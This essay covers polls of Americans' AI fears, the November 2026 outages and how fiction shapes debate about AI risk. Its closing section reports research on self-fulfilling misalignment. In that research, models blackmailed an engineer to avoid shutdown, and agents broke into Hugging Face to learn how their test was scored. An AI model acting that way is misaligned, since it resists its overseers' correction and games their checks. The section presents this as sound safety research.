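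Job loss moves clearly ahead of extinction when people choose their worries from a list. Anthropic asked Americans which effects of AI worried them, and 64 per cent chose job loss, the most common answer in every state. Losing the ability to think for oneself came second, with 56 per cent. An AI that goes rogue and destroys civilisation came last, with 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Anthropic's item covers only a rogue AI, while Quinnipiac's question leaves open whether the threat comes from a machine acting alone or from people using it. Choosing from a list also makes people compare dangers, whereas people in Quinnipiac's survey could say they were very concerned about survival without weighing it against other worries.

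When people rate the two fears separately, they rate them about equally. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who was among those interviewed, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he later brought up *The Terminator*.

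Fear of extinction has little effect on what voters treat as urgent. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. While 27 per cent thought AI would probably end humanity, 25 per cent thought so without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else, a difference small enough to come from rounding. Those who expected extinction may have doubted that politicians could do anything, or they may not have meant the answer very seriously.

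Chapman University surveys Americans each year about their fears. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2 per cent were afraid of AI replacing people at work, while 44.6 per cent were afraid of being unemployed. Some people evidently expect AI to take other people's jobs. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, the university found in April 2026 that 51.9 per cent were afraid AI would harm politics and 49.7 per cent were afraid it would harm the economy. In both years, more people were afraid of corrupt officials than of AI.

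Support for pausing AI development seems to depend on whether a poll offers a middle option. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing, 48 per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, including slowing down. In that poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Many of the people who chose a pause in the Politico poll probably wanted something milder, though a campaigner could quote its figures as strong support for a pause.

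Poll results depend on how pollsters recruit people as well as on what they ask. Roser left out every survey that relied on volunteers who sign up online, because such surveys can be badly inaccurate. One found that a fifth of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew, which recruits its panel at random, found 3 per cent. YouGov, which CBS News used, recruits volunteers and then weights their answers to match the population. Its results agree with Quinnipiac's telephone poll in one respect, since both found more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone.

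Concern had also begun to divide along political lines. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals may have been reacting to Trump's support for the industry as well as to AI itself. Even so, 60 per cent of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk.

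The newest survey on loss of control comes from Russia. Between 3 and 6 November, the pollster Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent thought them justified, though its detailed figures add up to 59. Older Russians were more worried than younger ones, and 68 per cent of those over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the Associated Press poll, by contrast, younger Americans were more worried than older ones about the speed of AI's development.

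### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email began to fail on 12 November 2026. The next day a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for nearly five hours. On 16 November payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase ran late, and United Airlines held its departures for about an hour and forty minutes. On 17 November Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency's internal network all had trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

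Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, suggested on television on 16 November that AI might be responsible. He was 98 per cent certain that nobody had attacked the systems, but a technology expert he did not name had told him that "super intelligence" might be writing and repairing its own code so fast that older systems could not keep up. Mullin thought this "kind of makes sense". Outlook India points out that he offered no technical evidence and identified no AI program involved.

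Investigators and companies gave separate explanations. Aviation investigators focused on a router that a contractor had installed at a radio facility in Arkansas, which set off about a thousand connection attempts every four or five seconds and overloaded the network. Microsoft ruled out AI agents and blamed a software defect that had gone unnoticed for months, combined with extra traffic and reduced server capacity. JPMorgan Chase found a software bug, and pilots at United reported problems with a system that calculates an aircraft's weight before take-off. Officials and the developer of an AI tool for managing air traffic said the tool had played no part, though suspicion was natural because the aviation agency had announced on 10 November that it would extend the tool to the whole country.

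Some experts doubted that so many failures could be a coincidence. T. J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that this was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared cause, such as a common supplier or AI. He did not say how often large systems fail in an ordinary week, so nobody can tell from his claim how unusual the week was. Reporters also look harder for outages after a national one. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common cause very unlikely but would not rule it out.

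Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that AI had played a less direct role. He argued that people now use AI to find weaknesses in enormous numbers of systems very quickly, so companies and agencies have to repair them all at once, and hurried repairs cause failures. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also blamed the patching and upgrading of old systems. Warner's explanation does not depend on a rogue machine, and it fits the FBI's earlier warning, on 13 November, that criminals were using an AI system to automate break-ins. But Microsoft's defect had been in place for months, and nobody had yet connected the Arkansas router to an urgent repair.

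Four days after the flights stopped, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy admitted he still did not know the root cause. Reporters asked California Governor Gavin Newsom whether AI was going rogue and whether people should stock up on food and toilet paper. He answered that they "should always be saving up for a rainy day".

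## What fiction has and has not done to the serious discussion

The reporters who asked Gavin Newsom whether AI was going rogue did not have to explain what they meant, because films had long since made the idea familiar. Fiction may affect serious discussion of machines by supplying words and ideas, drawing people into the field, changing what the public thinks, and making the subject easy to ridicule. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others. Researchers have also begun to test whether stories about machine takeovers affect language models trained on text that includes them.

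### Words and ideas

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted their findings into the same four pairs of hopes and fears that they used in their survey of the British public.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives ("immortality") | Losing one's identity ("inhumanity") |
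| A life free of work ("ease") | Becoming redundant ("obsolescence") |
| Having one's desires fulfilled ("gratification") | People becoming redundant to each other ("alienation") |
| Power over others ("dominance") | AI turning against people ("uprising") |

Cave and Dihal connect each hope to its paired fear through the idea of control. *R.U.R.* contains at least two of these pairs. In one, Domin promises people ease, and they are no longer needed. In another, governments buy Robots to dominate their enemies, and the Robots rise up.

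Obsolescence and uprising are the fears in the table closest to job loss and loss of control, but neither is an exact match. Obsolescence is broader than unemployment, since the displaced workers in *Player Piano* have houses and food but nobody needs them. People can also lose control without an uprising, as they do in Butler's future and in the one that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. A revolt makes a better plot than a slow handover, which may be one reason so many people picture loss of control as a revolt.

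The classification shows which ideas recur but not who had them first. Scientists and storytellers have taken ideas from each other. Turing took his prediction about machines from *Erewhon*, and Kubrick asked Good and Minsky for advice before he filmed HAL.

Official documents that borrow ideas from fiction can leave out the warnings that came with them. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Asimov's laws of robotics, and calls this "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device. In many of Asimov's stories, the laws produce results that nobody wanted. The reference shows that someone writing an official document expected readers to recognise the laws, but it does not show that the Navy planned to build them into anything.

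Documents like these are good evidence that fiction has supplied vocabulary and examples, but weaker evidence that people would have missed the underlying problem without it. Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice as an illustration, but he also had a real example in IBM's checkers program. *WarGames* is the clearest case of a story changing what officials asked about, though they already had an expert's warning about the same weakness.

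### Researchers who read science fiction

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. In *What AI researchers read*, they identified six areas in which literature plays a part: choosing a research topic, choosing a career, forming communities, communicating about science, thinking about ethics, and imagining how technology and society might develop together.

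One of the researchers said Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on their decision to specialise in cognitive robotics, according to an LSE (2022) article about the interviews. The article compares this researcher to Susan Calvin, Asimov's robot psychologist. It also mentions that a major British AI research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a utopia run largely by superintelligent machines.

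Technology founders have given similar accounts of their own influences. Nautilus reports that Jeff Bezos credits Banks's novels, Sergey Brin of Google credits Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, and Bill Gates credits Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Elon Musk named SpaceX landing vessels after starships in Banks's books.

These accounts make it likely that fiction helped some people choose their careers, but they do not show how many. People also tend to tell their life stories more neatly than they happened. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call their study a pilot, and it had no comparison group. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow young readers of Asimov and similar young people who had not read him, and count how many in each group went into AI. Many of the readers presumably went into other fields.

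Of the authors they named, Asimov disliked stories of robot revolt, and Banks's machines are mostly likeable. If fiction recruited people to build AI, much of that fiction was hopeful. Anyone who thinks stories have distorted the field should therefore ask whether they made researchers too confident, as well as whether they made the public too afraid.

### Viewers and opinion

In a 2018 study, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction explains why many Americans oppose autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten people. Young and Carpenter described the study in Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research.

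Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and asked which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinions of autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds. The other half gave their opinions first. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

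Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen many science-fiction films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the difference was larger when the film questions came first. The question order had this effect only among the most devoted viewers.

The link between viewing and opposition is a correlation, because Young and Carpenter could not control who had spent years watching films about robots. People who distrust military technology may enjoy films that express the same distrust, or something else, such as age or politics, may explain both the distrust and the viewing. The researchers did control who answered the film questions first, so the effect of that reminder on devoted viewers is better evidence. It suggests that these viewers do draw on films when something brings the films to mind.

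The result for everyone else does not rule out an influence from films. With 500 people in each half, a gap of up to about six percentage points could arise by chance, so a small effect might have escaped notice. A list of film titles also gives people very little exposure to science fiction. Almost every American adult already knows something of *The Terminator*, including those who answered the film questions last. If the film had made the whole country a little more afraid of armed machines, it would have affected both halves of the sample equally, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect.

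Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their opinions in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or military reasons. This is some evidence that people had thought about the weapons themselves, although people don't always know where their opinions came from.

In an earlier article for the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reported that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether the question used the campaign's name, which includes "killer robots", or a neutral description. The phrase did, however, seem to affect press coverage. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter also interviewed the campaign's leaders and attended its main events. Her findings suggest that a phrase from science fiction can help campaigners get a subject into the newspapers without changing what readers think of it.

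Other experiments show that stories can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in government or their belief that they could influence it. The experiments were not about AI, but they show that a story's effect may differ from the one critics expect, and that researchers can detect it by giving people the story instead of asking what they have already seen.

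Hoes and Gilardi used that method for AI in 2024 and found that warnings of extinction raised people's estimates of the danger. But their participants read news items, not fiction, and answered immediately afterwards. To test a film's effect, researchers would have to show it to some people and a different film to others, then ask both groups about AI weeks later.

International comparisons are even harder to interpret. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the friendly robot cat of Japanese comics, and asks why Western stories so often make intelligent machines aggressive. If Japanese people turned out to be less afraid of AI, the stories might have made them so, or a public that already liked robots might have bought more comics about friendly ones.

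### A subject that is easy to laugh at

*Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion article in the London business newspaper City AM, shows how fiction can help someone dismiss an argument. It calls Nick Bostrom's paperclip machine absurd and "very early science fiction", taken straight from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem of 1797. It also claims that Bostrom expects machines to be hostile.

The comparison with the poem is quite accurate, but it counts against the article's own account of Bostrom, because the broom that floods the house is no more hostile than the paperclip machine. A critic could reasonably argue that nobody will build a machine like the broom, or that its owner will always be able to stop it, but pointing out that a poet thought of it first supports neither argument.

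City AM also compares AI with an eagle, which sees far better than people but is no threat to them. The comparison doesn't answer Bostrom, because an eagle has only one superhuman ability and he was writing about superintelligence, which would far surpass people in almost every kind of thinking.

Between May 2017 and May 2018, the Royal Society held four workshops in Cambridge and London on stories about AI. It warned that extreme utopian and dystopian stories exaggerate hopes and fears and can misdirect debate. Its examples of harm include the sexualised female robots in films such as *Ex Machina*, which have little to do with job loss or extinction.

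Ridicule plausibly hindered serious work, and the shouting at Omohundro's talks and the red-eyed skeletons in newspapers are consistent with this. Its effect is hard to measure because researchers had another reason to ignore the subject. For long periods their machines could barely recognise a chair, which would have been reason enough on its own. Films such as *The Terminator* also kept the idea of losing control alive in decades when hardly any scientist discussed it, so overall they may have led people to take it more seriously or less.

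### Takeover stories as training data

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous amount of writing. This includes novels in which computers murder astronauts, summaries of films with similar plots, and long discussions of how a real AI might deceive its makers. A developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant. If the model's predictions of what an AI assistant would do are based partly on what AIs do in its training text, the stories might help produce the behaviour they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means a system's aims or actions differ from what people want.

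Anthropic had a reason to take the idea seriously. In its 2025 tests, which used invented scenarios, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of trials.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned), far fewer than the leading commercial systems have, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

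The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text. For a second, they removed most text about AI, along with unfavourable mentions of intelligent nonhuman characters such as HAL, using a list of blocked terms that matched about 9 per cent of the documents. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AIs in high-stakes situations and were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, passages of science fiction and film summaries. The AIs behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

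Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. The harmful one served an instrumental goal, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had based the first group of questions on articles and the second on textbooks. The added documents dealt with situations similar to those in the first group, and the researchers wrote none for the second.

| Training text | Harmful choice, article questions | Harmful choice, textbook questions |
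|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good behaviour had a very large effect, which carried over to questions the documents had not covered, while examples of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over. The version with extra bad examples chose the harmful one of two options 51 per cent of the time, barely more often than if it had guessed at random.

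Companies train commercial models further before release to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all their models a simple version of this training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose harm 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, though a simple version of the theory predicts the opposite. The researchers suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

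A forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that harmless further training on other subjects moves models back towards their earlier rates. If a company relies only on the final stage of training, its customers might therefore undo some of that work by accident.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed technical discussions of AI safety and ordinary news about AI. Articles by people who warn about loss of control may therefore matter as much as *The Terminator*. When Tice and colleagues tried adding only stories, the results were poor. One set put a cheerful and steadfast AI companion into old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. The researchers think that such stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, and that their situations were too unlike the test. Takeover stories are closer to the test because they involve machines that resist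 being switched off, so they could still have an effect even though the stories about good AI had little.

The researchers also used small models that could not carry out long tasks, and they had the resources for only one training run of each kind. A model that picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question may still act differently when it has tools and a job to finish.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, partly tested this. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and programming, without any safety training that might have hidden the difference.

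On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. In realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the untouched model. In tasks where the models used tools, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour of any kind may make the issue more noticeable to a model. It added only one kind of document, at only one stage, so other stories or larger amounts might still have an effect.

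Anthropic was more confident that fiction was to blame. In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues wrote in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour from AIs. They think it mistook the blackmail test for the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story. An Ars Technica article, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, also quotes Anthropic as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

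Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. In a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This is what we would expect if training had taught it how Claude behaves but not how other AIs behave. They also had a model write new stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Training on these stories reduced bad behaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that training on a large set of constitutional documents and positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

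These experiments show that good stories can help, but they don't show that bad stories caused the problem. To test that, Anthropic would have had to remove takeover stories from the training text and leave everything else in. Anthropic's main explanation is that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, while the blackmail test gave it tools and a task. Training on examples in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma also worked very well, and those were not stories about AIs.

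Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, but it admits that its methods cannot rule out catastrophic action by a model. A commenter on *Claude is Now Alignment Pretrained*, a forum post welcoming the work, cautioned that a model may learn something that matches good values in every situation its makers can test but differs from them when the model has more power.

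The right remedy depends on the cause. If a model blackmails an engineer because AIs in stories do so, training it on better stories may solve the problem. That would not help with Omohundro's chess robot, which would resist being unplugged even if it had never been exposed to fiction. Real systems may misbehave for both kinds of reason. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done so to find out how their test was scored, a motive they would not have learned from *The Terminator*.

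### Does it matter where the fear came from?

Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter dismissed Hinton's warning in 2023 as science fiction presented as science. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the subject to an ideology instead. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they grouped seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings with technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. They argued that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the same beliefs drive both the race to build a generally intelligent machine and much of the alarm about it.

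Neither origin can show that the fear is false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. Wells had most of the details wrong, and his bombs went on exploding for days. But whether a bomb was possible depended on how many neutrons a splitting atom releases, which physicists could measure regardless of where the idea came from. Stories have also suggested many dangers that did not exist, such as an invasion from Mars, which astronomers ruled out by observing the planet.

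The origin of a belief does matter when the only evidence for it is somebody's word. Suppose a person puts the chance of some danger at 10 per cent and then hears a group of experts warn about it. If the experts would be three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it is not, the person should raise the estimate to 25 per cent. But if the experts grew up on stories about this danger, and would give the warning with 90 per cent probability if it were real and 80 per cent if it were not, the estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent. Discovering the bias removes most of the warning's support, but it does not bring the estimate below 10 per cent, because the experts' fondness for disaster stories is not evidence of safety.

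This makes the objection fair against some claims about extinction. When a researcher gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and cannot explain the number, readers are relying on that person's judgement and can reasonably ask what shaped it. Agreement among people who share friends, funders and favourite books is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. Signatures on an open letter should therefore count for somewhat less, although Hinton's counts for more because he had recently changed his mind. Readers can also fairly suspect a scenario that closely follows the plot of a film, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave in his essay on fictional evidence.

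The objection is much weaker against an argument whose steps anyone can check. Koçak and colleagues compared the reasoning of Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block attacks by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to keeping an extremely complex program free of errors for a century, with no second chance after a mistake. They disagree about how quickly machines will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and knowing what fiction either man likes would not help settle those questions.

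Gebru and Torres have a stronger case when they explain why companies and donors have put so much money into general intelligence. Beliefs about a glorious future can help explain that, and they deserve criticism if they lead people to neglect those alive now. But the ideology doesn't fully explain where the fear came from, because Turing and Wiener had raised the problem decades before longtermism had a name. Gebru and Torres also recommend building systems for limited, well-defined purposes so that engineers can test them properly, a recommendation that someone afraid of losing control could also support.

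Hopes about machines also appear in fiction, so anyone who rejects the fear because of its fictional origins has the same reason to doubt the hopes. In Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, Domin promises a world without work, and Banks's novels describe one that several technology billionaires admire. If stories have made people too ready to believe in a robot revolt, they may also have persuaded investors too easily that a machine will look after everybody.
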